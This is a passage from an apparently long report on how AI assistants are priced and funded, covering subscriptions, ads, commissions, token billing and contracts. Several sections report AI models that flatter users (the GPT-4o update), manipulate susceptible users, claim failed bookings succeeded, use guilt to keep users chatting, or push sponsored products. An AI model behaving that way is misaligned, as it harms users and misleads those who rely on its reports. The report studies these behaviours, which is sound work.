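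These complaints are weak evidence that anyone secretly swapped a model, though they do suggest that subscribers couldn't check. Settling the question would require someone to run the same tasks through an ordinary subscription every week and publish the scores, or a provider to let an auditor compare the model it advertised with the one it ran. In the Claude Code episode, Anthropic did change the default effort, but its staff explained the change publicly.

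A usage cap reached halfway through a job can waste everything spent on the job so far. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report that users complain of losing a large part of their tokens to incomplete answers. An agent that stops after rewriting half a program may leave its user worse off than if it had never started.

### When success ends the subscription

A dating service loses two paying customers whenever it introduces a couple who stay together. This may give it a reason to make poor matches, depending on how many customers would otherwise give up and whether customers can tell good matching from bad. A simple model with two services, each charging $20 a month, illustrates this.

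| | Weak matching | Strong matching |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who find a partner each month | 5% | 20% |
| Customers who give up each month | 10% | 5% |
| Average length of subscription | 6.7 months | 4 months |
| Revenue per customer | $133 | $80 |
| Customers who eventually find a partner | 33% | 80% |

The strong service earns 40% less from each customer, although its customers do far better. If people can see the difference in quality, the strong service could recover that revenue. It could charge $33 a month, and its customers would spend no more in total than those of the weak one, with a much better chance of success. Or it could keep its price and attract two-thirds more customers. But if people can't see the difference until they have tried a service for months, weak matching makes more money, unless it is so weak that customers lose hope and leave.

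An assistant that teaches Spanish or treats insomnia is in a similar position. A learner who becomes fluent with Speak, the language app in Gupta's table, has less reason to renew. Learners may also find it hard to tell whether the lessons are to blame for slow progress. No evidence suggests that Speak holds anyone back, but a provider like it would lose revenue by teaching faster unless quicker results attracted enough new learners or justified a higher fee.

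The problem is much smaller for a general assistant. Someone who uses Claude to win a dispute with a landlord will have a tax return to do in the spring, and the first success makes them more likely to use Claude again. The worry applies mainly to products that solve a single, non-recurring problem at a pace the provider controls and the user can't judge. Almost none of these conditions hold for a coding assistant, since programmers always have more to build and can usually see whether the program runs.

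The cost of computing also makes AI assistants different from dating services. On a flat fee, the provider gains from a long subscription but loses money on each message, so it has little reason to drag out a conversation. It would do better with a slow language course, such as one that offers a short lesson each day and locks the next until tomorrow. Outsiders would find this hard to criticise, because short, regular practice is also a good way to learn a language.

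A single fee for the whole course would remove the provider's reason to prolong it. But the provider would then be paid in full on the first day, and only its reputation would give it a reason to teach well.

### What users gain from a flat fee

When people buy their own subscription, the company's revenue comes from the person the assistant is supposed to help, and its answers don't have to satisfy an advertiser. This advantage is weaker when an employer pays or when the plan also carries ads. A subscription company may also come to treat daily use as a sign that people will renew, as OpenAI's targets for active users suggest. It would then face some of the same pressures as a company funded by ads.

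Predictable bills matter too. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen mention hearing of a single student who accidentally used up the token budget for an entire course. A subscriber with a usage cap who made the same mistake could lose an afternoon, but would not face a large bill. A flat fee also lets people experiment. Someone still learning what an assistant can do might never try if each attempt cost money.

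Dissatisfied users can also leave, and some do. Axios described OpenAI using Anthropic's new limits to attract Anthropic's heaviest users to Codex, and several programmers in The AI Downside's collection said they had cancelled Claude or Cursor and moved to Codex or DeepSeek. GitHub offered refunds to people who disliked its new limits. But the customers companies publicly compete for are heavy users, who notice changes and may be unprofitable anyway. Light users who forget about their subscriptions bring in the most money but put little pressure on the provider to improve.

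### Wallets and two-part tariffs

An unlimited plan also encourages waste. The user in the worked example will ask any question that has some value to them, even if it's worth less than the 9 cents it costs the provider to answer. The economists Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Alex Smolin have worked out which price menus suit a provider that can't see what its customers use tokens for. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a summary from the Toulouse School of Economics, where Smolin works, explains the main result. The value people get from tokens grows regularly enough that one number, a person's total demand for computing, can represent all their different tasks. The provider can therefore offer a few token budgets and let each person choose one.

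The best plan for the provider can be a wallet of credits that the user spends freely until it runs out, a promise to spend a minimum amount in return for cheaper tokens, or a two-part tariff, which combines a fixed fee with a price for each token. Under a profit-maximising menu, heavy users generally pay more in total but may pay less per token. The most efficient price for a token, however, is what it costs to produce. Under the theory, the constant price per token that developers pay is a sign that providers are putting growth ahead of immediate profit.

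The plans create different incentives for the provider across the three users above. With a $20 wallet that charges 9 cents a request, the heavy user has to stop after 222 requests, and the provider breaks even on them. The provider earns $18.20 from the light user, mostly from unspent credits. With a fee of $11 plus 9 cents a request, the light user pays $12.80, the typical user $20 and the heavy user $65. The provider earns $11 from each, so it has no reason to prefer one over another or to hope that any of them stays away.

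Many current plans combine a subscription with usage-based charges. ChatGPT, for example, sells credits to subscribers who use up their allowance. The theory assumes that people choose the plan that fits their expected use, but the gym study gives reason to doubt that they choose well. Someone who expects to use twice as many tokens as they will is likely to buy too many.

What happens to unused credits therefore matters a great deal. Gupta found that the video company HeyGen lets customers carry them into the next month, while Midjourney doesn't for its fast mode. GitHub now lets a business pool its employees' credits, so a programmer who runs out can use what a colleague has left.

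## How do engagement and advertising change an assistant's behaviour?

A provider that depends on renewals wants people to like its assistant and keep opening it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that users seemed to like in testing, then withdrew it within days because it flattered them.

### The GPT-4o update

The update changed GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

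OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement by itself, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The thumbs data probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

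Before release, the model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a product comparison (A/B test) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company released the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease.

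Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people who tried this version, which staff called HH, were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for the model's behaviour thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so a change that harmed only one user in a thousand could have harmed half a million people.

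OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer, which is only part of what makes it a good one. As Holmström and Milgrom would predict, rewarding that part more strongly made the rest worse.

### Revenue as a cause

Advertising cannot explain the update, because OpenAI had not launched ads even nine months later, when it published *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Consumers paid through subscriptions. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites a reported 35 million Plus or Pro subscribers among 800 million weekly users in October 2025. At $20 a month, they would pay about $8.4 billion a year, excluding Pro's higher price and any business plans. The article puts OpenAI's total 2025 revenue at $20 billion.

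But a subscription company also has reasons to care about approval and return visits, since a free user who keeps coming back may eventually pay. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also said that it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that people ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe "for the long haul".

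Return visits are a better measure than minutes, because someone who gets a quick, correct answer will probably come back. But HH did well on return visits too, and the measure doesn't show whether people come back because the assistant solved their problem or because it praises them. On the day of that statement, Willison (2025) quoted Turley, the head of ChatGPT, saying that ChatGPT was about to reach 700 million weekly users. The "Code Orange" and the target for more daily users came two months later, so the company set usage targets despite its stated preference for usefulness.

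The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, made stronger accusations when they sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that the company designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence, and in an amended complaint in October they added that OpenAI had weakened its rules on conversations about self-harm to increase engagement. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. The complaint is only one side's case, and internal messages about why managers wanted particular numbers would be much better evidence.

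The episode shows that user approval can push a model towards flattery, and that managers can overrule their own experts because usage numbers are good. It does not show that anyone chose flattery to make money, since a charity that trained on thumbs-up data could have made the same mistake, and OpenAI withdrew the update even though users had liked it.

The reaction to GPT-5 suggests that subscribers can also push a provider towards agreeable models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a warmer companion, and within days the company restored access to the old model for paying customers. Some of them had missed it for other reasons, such as its creative writing, but OpenAI had learned that people would pay for the model's personality. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

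### Training for longer conversations and better ratings

Experiments can separate effects that are mixed together in OpenAI's account. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine and colleagues (2023) optimised for engagement on Chai, an app where people talk to invented characters. They trained a reward model on signs that a user would continue the conversation after a given message. The chatbot then generated several replies each time and sent the one with the highest score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%.

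The underlying model, GPT-J, is much smaller and less capable than today's models, but the method would work with any model. It only requires keeping whatever makes people reply, so the characters could become needy or flattering without anyone deciding that they should. The study measured how long people stayed and whether they returned, not whether the extra conversation did them any good.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on ratings from simulated users played by another language model. A booking assistant learned to claim it had made a reservation when the booking had failed, because users who believed it gave good ratings. A model in a therapy setting learned to encourage a user's drug habit.

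Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise those users and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that looked only at average ratings would have seen an improvement. Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into the training and using a second model to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation.

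They designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, which real people may do less often. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory. Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially distorting conversations more often than to ordinary ones, so training on those ratings without correction would reward some of the conversations a provider should most want to avoid.

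### Why people don't punish flattery

A provider would lose customers by allowing flattery if it made people trust an assistant less. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether flattery reduces trust in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

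In one of two experiments with a total of 1,604 people, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering model or one more willing to disagree. People who talked to the flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The version of the study published in *Science* in 2026 adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people, and reaches the same conclusions.

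The 11 models are now out of date, so the 50% figure may not describe current assistants. The finding about people is likely to last longer. Competition won't stop assistants from siding too readily with users, because customers experience this as quality. A user who has just heard that their sister is being unreasonable can't easily find out what a franker assistant would have said, and the damage shows up in the relationship, not in the app.

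*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 replies to users saying goodbye on six popular companion apps. Roughly two in five replies used tactics to keep the user there, such as making them feel guilty or hinting at a secret. One of the six, the wellness app Flourish, never did this, so these tactics aren't an unavoidable feature of the technology.

In follow-up experiments with 3,300 American adults, the manipulative goodbyes increased engagement after the farewell by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The more coercive messages also made them more likely to say they would quit the app. A company would keep these goodbyes if it judged success by the number of messages, but might drop them if it looked at renewals. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies trained their models to do this or the models simply imitated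 clingy characters in fiction.

### How ChatGPT's ads work

Advertising gives a provider a more direct reason to want users' attention than subscriptions do. ChatGPT's ads began in February 2026 at $60 per thousand views, with a minimum commitment of $200,000, according to PPC Land. In May, OpenAI introduced per-click bidding and let smaller businesses buy ads themselves (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). OpenAI reported that by late August, most campaigns used bids per click or bids aimed at a result such as a sale.

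At the launch price, OpenAI earned 6 cents each time someone saw an ad. An advertiser who pays $3 a click brings in as much only if at least 2% of viewers click. A provider that charges by the click therefore has an incentive to find people who are ready to buy. If it charges by the view, it benefits from any conversation that continues.

To advertise in ChatGPT, a company sets a maximum bid, for which OpenAI suggests $3 to $5 a click, and can describe the kinds of conversation where its product might be relevant, according to OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*. A language model interprets what the user wants over several messages and runs the auction, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). The auction considers relevance as well as price. It is a second-price auction, so the winner pays only what was needed to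 beat the runner-up.

OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but a typical auction of this kind multiplies each bid by a relevance score. Suppose someone asks how to stop their knees hurting when they run. A shoe shop with a relevance of 0.8 bids $3 and a holiday company with a relevance of 0.4 bids $5. The shoe shop scores 2.4 and the holiday company 2.0, so the shoe shop wins. It pays $2.50, the bid that would have tied the two scores. An irrelevant advertiser can still win, but has to pay a lot more for each click.

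Advertisers may not keep paying these prices. Rijo calculates that a ChatGPT click would need to cost about $0.26 to give advertisers the return they get from Google, while the one known account paid $1.72. If the price fell that far, OpenAI would need more than six times as many clicks to earn the same amount. One account is weak evidence, and Osmundson notes that OpenAI has published no benchmarks to explain why prices vary so much. But a company that relies on ad revenue would be under the most pressure to loosen its rules when clicks lost value.

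### OpenAI's rules and Anthropic's refusal

Before launching ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI promised that they would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. It also said that ads could not appear near discussions of health, mental health or politics. The ad system chooses ads using the conversation and, if personalisation is on, some information from elsewhere in ChatGPT. OpenAI shows no ads to people it believes are under 18. It says people on the free tier can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages a day.

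The rules include a promise not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The promise doesn't cover return visits, which also create chances to show ads. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it pays attention to whether users return.

OpenAI has expanded its advertising business quickly. It first planned to put ads at the bottom of answers, but in October 2026 OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* announced visual ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. Later that month, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and that ads were available in 89 countries. This expansion doesn't break the rules, but it gives OpenAI more ad revenue to protect.

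Anthropic expected this kind of growth when it explained why it would keep Claude free of ads in *Claude is a space to think*. It argued that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets. Its main example is a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale. Anthropic said that even ads kept separate from the answers would encourage a company to increase how long people spend with the assistant and how often they return.

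Anthropic also said that researchers don't yet understand well how the goals a company sets turn into a model's behaviour, so the effects of an advertising goal would be hard to predict. The GPT-4o update supports that point, since OpenAI didn't foresee the combined effect of several small changes.

Refusing ads is easier for Anthropic, which earns its money from businesses and subscribers and has far fewer free users to support. Refusing them also helps sell Claude. The drawback is that ads can fund access for people who would otherwise get a weaker assistant or none. Song Tae-seop (2026) reports on the Korean site Wikitree that ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in December, out of more than 1.2 billion weekly users, which means more than nine in ten pay nothing.

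*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that labelling ads doesn't show whether OpenAI keeps its promise that ads won't influence answers, because users can't audit whether it has subtly adjusted the answer above the ad. A researcher could ask the same shopping questions on free accounts and ad-free Plus accounts and count how often each recommends an advertiser. This would reveal whether the model favoured sponsors only on the free tier. But if ad revenue had affected the training of a model that both tiers share, both sets of answers would have the same bias and the comparison would miss it.

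### Do models favour sponsors?

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models behave when instructions to promote a product set a company's interest against the user's. Most models sided with the company in many situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative in 83% of trials, and GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase to bring up a sponsored option in 94%. Newer models have since replaced both, but the results suggest that ordinary safety training did not teach the models to refuse to promote products against the user's interest.

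*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi et al., 2026) tested whether an AI model could steer buyers towards sponsored products. About 2,000 people chose an e-book, using either a conventional search page or a conversation with an AI model. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the model tried to persuade people to take one, 61% did, compared with 22% of those who saw sponsored books placed prominently in search results. Most people didn't notice the steering, and a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference.

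An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot that sometimes worked product placements into its answers. Participants had trouble spotting the ads and preferred the answers that contained them.

In all three studies, researchers told the model to promote something, which OpenAI says it does not do. The studies show what a provider could gain by breaking such a promise, and that users would be unlikely to notice. They also suggest that labels may not protect users if ads ever move from below the answer into the conversation. In August OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, but did not explain what that meant.

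### Agents that shop

An agent that can buy things can also earn its provider a commission on each sale. Meta reportedly plans to fund Muse, its free personal agent, by taking a cut of transactions (Newsroom America, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*). Businesses would pay the fee when Muse helps to complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*).

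OpenAI's agents, called Dots, are for paying subscribers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* announced a way for them to buy things, with a security check on every purchase. OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases at first, according to Owen's *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (2026), so for now it makes money from Dots through subscriptions. But in autumn 2025 it had launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT and charged the merchant a fee. OpenAI said the fee would not affect which products ChatGPT showed, but it ranked merchants selling the same item partly by whether they had Instant Checkout. It soon moved away from the feature, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

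Under commission, a merchant pays the provider only when a sale goes through. This resembles payment by results, but the result is the sale, which may not be what the user needed. Suppose a user's laptop no longer holds its charge and the provider earns 3% of whatever the user buys. The provider earns $1.80 from a $60 battery, $27 from a new $900 laptop, and nothing from advice to change a power setting. It also earns nothing from recommending a merchant who pays no commission, however good that merchant's prices are.

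*Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta has promised to keep Muse conversations away from advertising. That protects users' privacy but leaves the commission in place. Charging every merchant the same flat fee per order would be a better safeguard. It would remove the incentive to favour an expensive laptop over a battery, but not the incentive to favour buying over not buying. These sums are small so far. Song reports that AI agents made less than 1% of Black Friday payments.

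### When a subscription does no better

In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2023) model a platform that chooses how addictive to make its service. A more addictive service is worth less to people overall, but each further minute is harder to give up. A platform that earns money from attention will accept the loss in value to get more of their time, while one that can charge for access has a reason to keep the service worth paying for.

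A simplified example, with invented numbers, adds the cost of computing:

profit per user = fee + (r − c) × hours

Suppose ad revenue per hour of use, r, is 40 cents when there are ads, and the cost of serving an hour of use, c, is 10 cents. The provider can build a plain assistant that people use for 10 hours a month and that is worth $12 to them, or a sticky one that they use for 25 hours but that is worth only $4 because they regret much of the time. A provider without competitors can charge as much as users think the assistant is worth.

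| Arrangement | Profit from plain version | Profit from sticky version | Provider builds | What the user gains after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads, no fee | $3 | $7.50 | Sticky | $4 |
| Subscription, users judge its value correctly | $11 | $1.50 | Plain | $0 |
| Subscription, users think the sticky version is worth $15 | $11 | $12.50 | Sticky | −$11 |

In the second row, the subscription company builds the better assistant, but a monopolist charges as much as the assistant is worth to the user, who would be better off with the free, sticky one. If competition lowered the fee to $5, the user would gain $7. In the third row, users mistake a pleasant assistant for a useful one, as many participants did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The subscription company then builds the sticky version too, and its customers pay $15 for an assistant worth $4.

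Charging a fee and showing ads, as ChatGPT Go does, falls in between. With these numbers and users who judge correctly, the provider earns $15 from the plain version and $11.50 from the sticky one, so it builds the plain one. It would build the sticky one if ads brought in more than about 63 cents an hour.

Ichihashi and Kim show that when people have little attention to spare, more competition between ad-funded platforms can make all of them more addictive, because each tries to take time from the others. Platforms that charge a fee have to compete on how valuable the service seems, which protects users only as far as they can judge its value.

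## What does charging by the token reward, and can a contract do better?

A provider that charges by the token no longer gains when customers use the assistant less, but it earns more when the same job takes more tokens. The customer usually has to trust the provider's report of how many tokens the job took and which model did the work.

### Using more tokens than the job needs

At Claude Fable 5.2's price, stretching a 500-token summary to 1,500 tokens raises the customer's bill from 2 cents to 6. If half the price is profit, the provider earns 3 cents instead of 1, even if the customer would have preferred the shorter summary. Sreenivas and Larson (2026) point out in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* that token billing also gives an agent an incentive to overthink simple problems.

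Customers can see when an answer is wordy, but they often can't see the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which they also pay for. They can protect themselves by comparing the total cost of a job instead of the price per token. This works well for a thousand similar summaries, but badly for a large programming job that nobody will run twice.

### Misreporting the tokens

A dishonest provider can overcharge without generating extra text, because the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025, *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*). If a model writes "Damascus" as "Dam" and "ascus", the provider could report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge for four tokens instead of two. The customer sees the same word either way and can't tell how many tokens the model generated.

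Competition can make this worse. A dishonest provider could advertise a price 20% below an honest rival's and report 25% more tokens. It would earn the same from each answer and attract more customers.

One safeguard would be to make providers disclose how likely the model was to produce each token. A model would rarely split "Damascus" into four tokens, so the false report would look suspicious. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest division that still looks plausible is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. Artola Velasco and colleagues also wrote a simple program that splits a few tokens, checks whether the result is plausible, and reports the true count if it isn't. With a small Llama model, the program raised the bill by up to 11.2% under the loosest of three settings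 for which tokens the model may choose, but by only 0.28% under the strictest. These experiments used open models, so they show what a provider could get away with, not what any company does.

The proposed remedy is to charge by the character, since the provider can't change the number of characters without changing the text. If tokens average four characters, $40 per million tokens becomes $10 per million characters. The provider's average profit stays the same, though it earns less on text with fewer characters per token. This stops only one kind of overcharging. The provider still earns more from longer answers and can cut its costs by using a weaker model to write the same number of characters. Customers also can't count characters in reasoning they never see.

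### Running a cheaper model

A provider can also charge for one model and run a cheaper one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain why this is hard to detect from outside. The provider might use the cheaper model for only some requests, or recognise a test and answer it with the model the customer paid for.

Most of the evidence comes from resellers, which pass customers' requests on to a model developer, often at a discount. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at each of three unofficial resellers. Eleven of the 24 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 answered more like a small open model.

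Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the three resellers. It passed the fingerprint test at all three, so substitution may not explain the difference. A customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the drop in accuracy.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of 20 resellers of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Accuracy differed from the official service at seven of the ten cheap resellers, but at only two of the ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would still arise by chance about 7% of the time.

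More worryingly, five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. At Fable's full input price, 60,000 extra tokens would add 48 cents to a request. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at one of these five. That reseller had charged for the extra tokens at exactly the listed price, so a customer who compared the bill with the price list would have found nothing wrong. The tests couldn't show whether the reseller had added its own long instructions to each request or inflated the count.

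Resellers can also change how much a model reasons. In *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) explain that a reseller that sells monthly subscriptions saves money by secretly lowering the reasoning effort a customer selected, while one that adds a markup to each token earns more by raising it.

The test sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the effort the customer paid for and once at a lower setting. If the reseller treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be better, and the chance that the answer at the paid setting is better seven times in a row is under 1%. For most models, an audit cost less than 20 cents. Six of seven commercial resellers failed for at least one model, and the violations included both lowered and raised effort. But the test only works where more effort gives noticeably better answers, and it could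 not certify 7 of the 27 models tried.

These studies provide little evidence about the model developers. The first two used the developers' own services as the standard of comparison, so they couldn't have detected cheating by a developer. A large developer has more to lose from a scandal than an anonymous reseller, but its customers can't see much more of what happens to their requests.

### The smallest fee that works

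Instead of checking which model ran, the payer can try to make the better one more profitable. Suppose a strong model costs the provider $0.50 per task and succeeds 80% of the time, while a weak one costs $0.10 and succeeds 60% of the time. The payer can see whether a task succeeded but not which model did it, and pays a fee F for each success. The provider's expected profit per task is

strong model: 0.80F − 0.50

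weak model: 0.60F − 0.10

The strong model is at least as profitable when

F ≥ (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.60) = $2.00

At that fee, the payer expects to pay 0.80 × $2.00 = $1.60 per task for $0.50 of computing. The provider keeps the other $1.10, and the payer can't recover it by offering a lower fee, because the provider would then switch to the weak model. At $1.90, for example, the provider would earn $1.02 per task from the strong model and $1.04 from the weak one.

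This extra cost can lead the payer to choose the worse model. The strong model is worth its extra $0.40 whenever a success is worth more than $2.00. But the payer could get the weak model for as little as $0.10 per task, so paying $1.60 for the strong one makes sense only if a success is worth more than $7.50. If a success is worth $5, the payer will choose the weak model, even though the two sides together would gain from using the strong one.

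Penalties could solve this. If the payer paid $0.90 for each success and the provider paid back $1.10 for each failure, the provider would still get $2.00 more for a success than for a failure, but the payer's expected cost would fall to $0.50. Contract theorists usually rule this out by assuming the provider never pays the customer. A real provider might also refuse, because it would lose money whenever a customer sent unusually hard tasks.

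The fee rises steeply as the weak model gets closer to the strong one:

| Weak model's success rate | Smallest fee per success | Expected payment per task |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| 60% | $2.00 | $1.60 |
| 70% | $4.00 | $3.20 |
| 75% | $8.00 | $6.40 |
| 79% | $40.00 | $32.00 |

If the weak model succeeds 70% of the time, the strong one produces one more success in every ten tasks. The fee for that one success has to cover the extra $0.40 on all ten tasks, or $4. When the models are almost equally good, the payer can tell almost nothing from a success about which one ran, so the payer has to offer a very large reward for a small difference in success rate.

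The payer can spend less by basing payment on more than one task. Suppose the payer sends two tasks at once and pays only if both succeed. The strong model succeeds at both 64% of the time and the weak one 36%, a wider gap than for a single task. A fee of about $2.86 for the pair is then enough, and the payer's expected spending falls from $1.60 to $0.91 per task.

### Checking only some of the answers

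Checking whether a task succeeded can also be expensive, especially if a person has to read the answer. Under the contracts in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), the payer can look at a cheap first signal before deciding whether to pay for a thorough check.

They computed the best contract for a provider choosing among three older OpenAI models, using existing data on the models' answers. The first signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. GPT-4o mini, the cheapest model, tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o, the most expensive, so a long answer was weak evidence that the provider had used the cheapest model. Under the best contract, the provider gets $0.03 for a long answer, which isn't checked. A human compares each short answer with a reference answer, and the provider gets $0.47 if the short answer is better.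 This makes GPT-4o the provider's best choice and leaves the payer 14% better off than the best contract that doesn't adapt to the first signal would, assuming an answer that beats the reference is worth $2.

So it can be better to check promising answers than suspicious ones. In a second case, the payer runs two tests on a piece of code and can then run more. When tests are cheap, the best policy is to run the extra ones if both pass. When they cost more, it is better to run them only if both fail, which rarely happens with a good model. When they are very expensive, the payer should stop at two.

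Checking tasks at random looks even cheaper. In the $2.00 example, the payer could check one task in ten and pay $20 for each success it finds. The expected fee would still be $1.60, but the cost of checking would fall by 90%. In theory the payer could check one task in a million and pay $2 million for each success it finds. Saig and colleagues consider such contracts impractical and study more realistic ones in which, for example, a check can only reduce the payment.

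### Customers who can leave at any time

The $2.00 fee also fails for some customers who decide when to stop. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) consider a customer who retries a task until it succeeds and then leaves. The provider collects a single fee whichever model it uses. The strong model needs 1.25 attempts on average, which cost the provider about $0.63 in total, while the weak one needs 1.67 attempts, which cost about $0.17. The provider therefore prefers the weak model, however high the fee is.

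This happens whenever the ratio of the strong model's cost to the weak model's is larger than the ratio of their success rates. On one coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 cost 3.4 times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but succeeded only 1.2 times as often. But if the customer loses nothing by retrying, the weak model is also the cheaper way to get the job done. The failure matters when a delay or a bad attempt does harm.

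A contract under which the customer pays only if every task succeeds doesn't work for a different kind of customer, one who leaves after the first failure. That customer never pays anything, so the provider runs its cheapest model.

Velasevic and colleagues propose paying the provider once, when the customer leaves, and only if the record of successes and failures is at least as likely under the strong model as under the weak one. In the example, the customer keeps a score that starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, and each failure by 0.40/0.20 = 2. The provider gets paid if the final score is 1 or less, so it takes three successes to make up for one failure.

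The payment must be large enough for the least favourable way the customer might decide to leave. For a single task, the formula gives the same $2.00 as before. For the customer who keeps retrying, the provider gets paid only if the first attempt succeeds, and the payment must be at least $2.29. This contract doesn't reduce the fee, but it restores the incentive that the ordinary success fee lost. It can be harsh on an honest provider, which would go unpaid whenever its first attempt failed. The customer can use a more lenient threshold, but must then offer a larger payment.

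### Choosing both the model and the effort

A provider also decides how many tokens to spend with the model it chooses. Sreenivas and Larson study a simple contract that covers both decisions by giving the provider a fixed share of the value of the result. In their model, accuracy rises with the number of tokens but levels off:

accuracy = M × (1 − e^(−kx))

Here x is the number of tokens, M is the best accuracy the model can reach, and k is how quickly it approaches that accuracy. A larger share makes the provider use more tokens and, above some threshold, switch to the stronger model.

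Suppose the weak model can reach 60% accuracy and the strong one 80%, and perfect accuracy is worth $100 to the payer. Suppose also that the provider needs a share of at least 4% before it spends any tokens on the weak model, and 9% for the strong one. The formulas then give:

| Provider's share | Model it runs | Accuracy | Payer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Weak | 48% | $38.40 |
| 30% | Weak | 52% | $36.40 |
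| 60% | Strong | 68% | $27.20 |

If the payer could insist on the strong model, the best share would be 30%, which would leave the payer with $39.20. But at 30% the provider runs the weak model, and it switches to the strong one only when the share reaches about 60%. The payer therefore does better to offer 20% and accept the weak model, as with the $5 success above.

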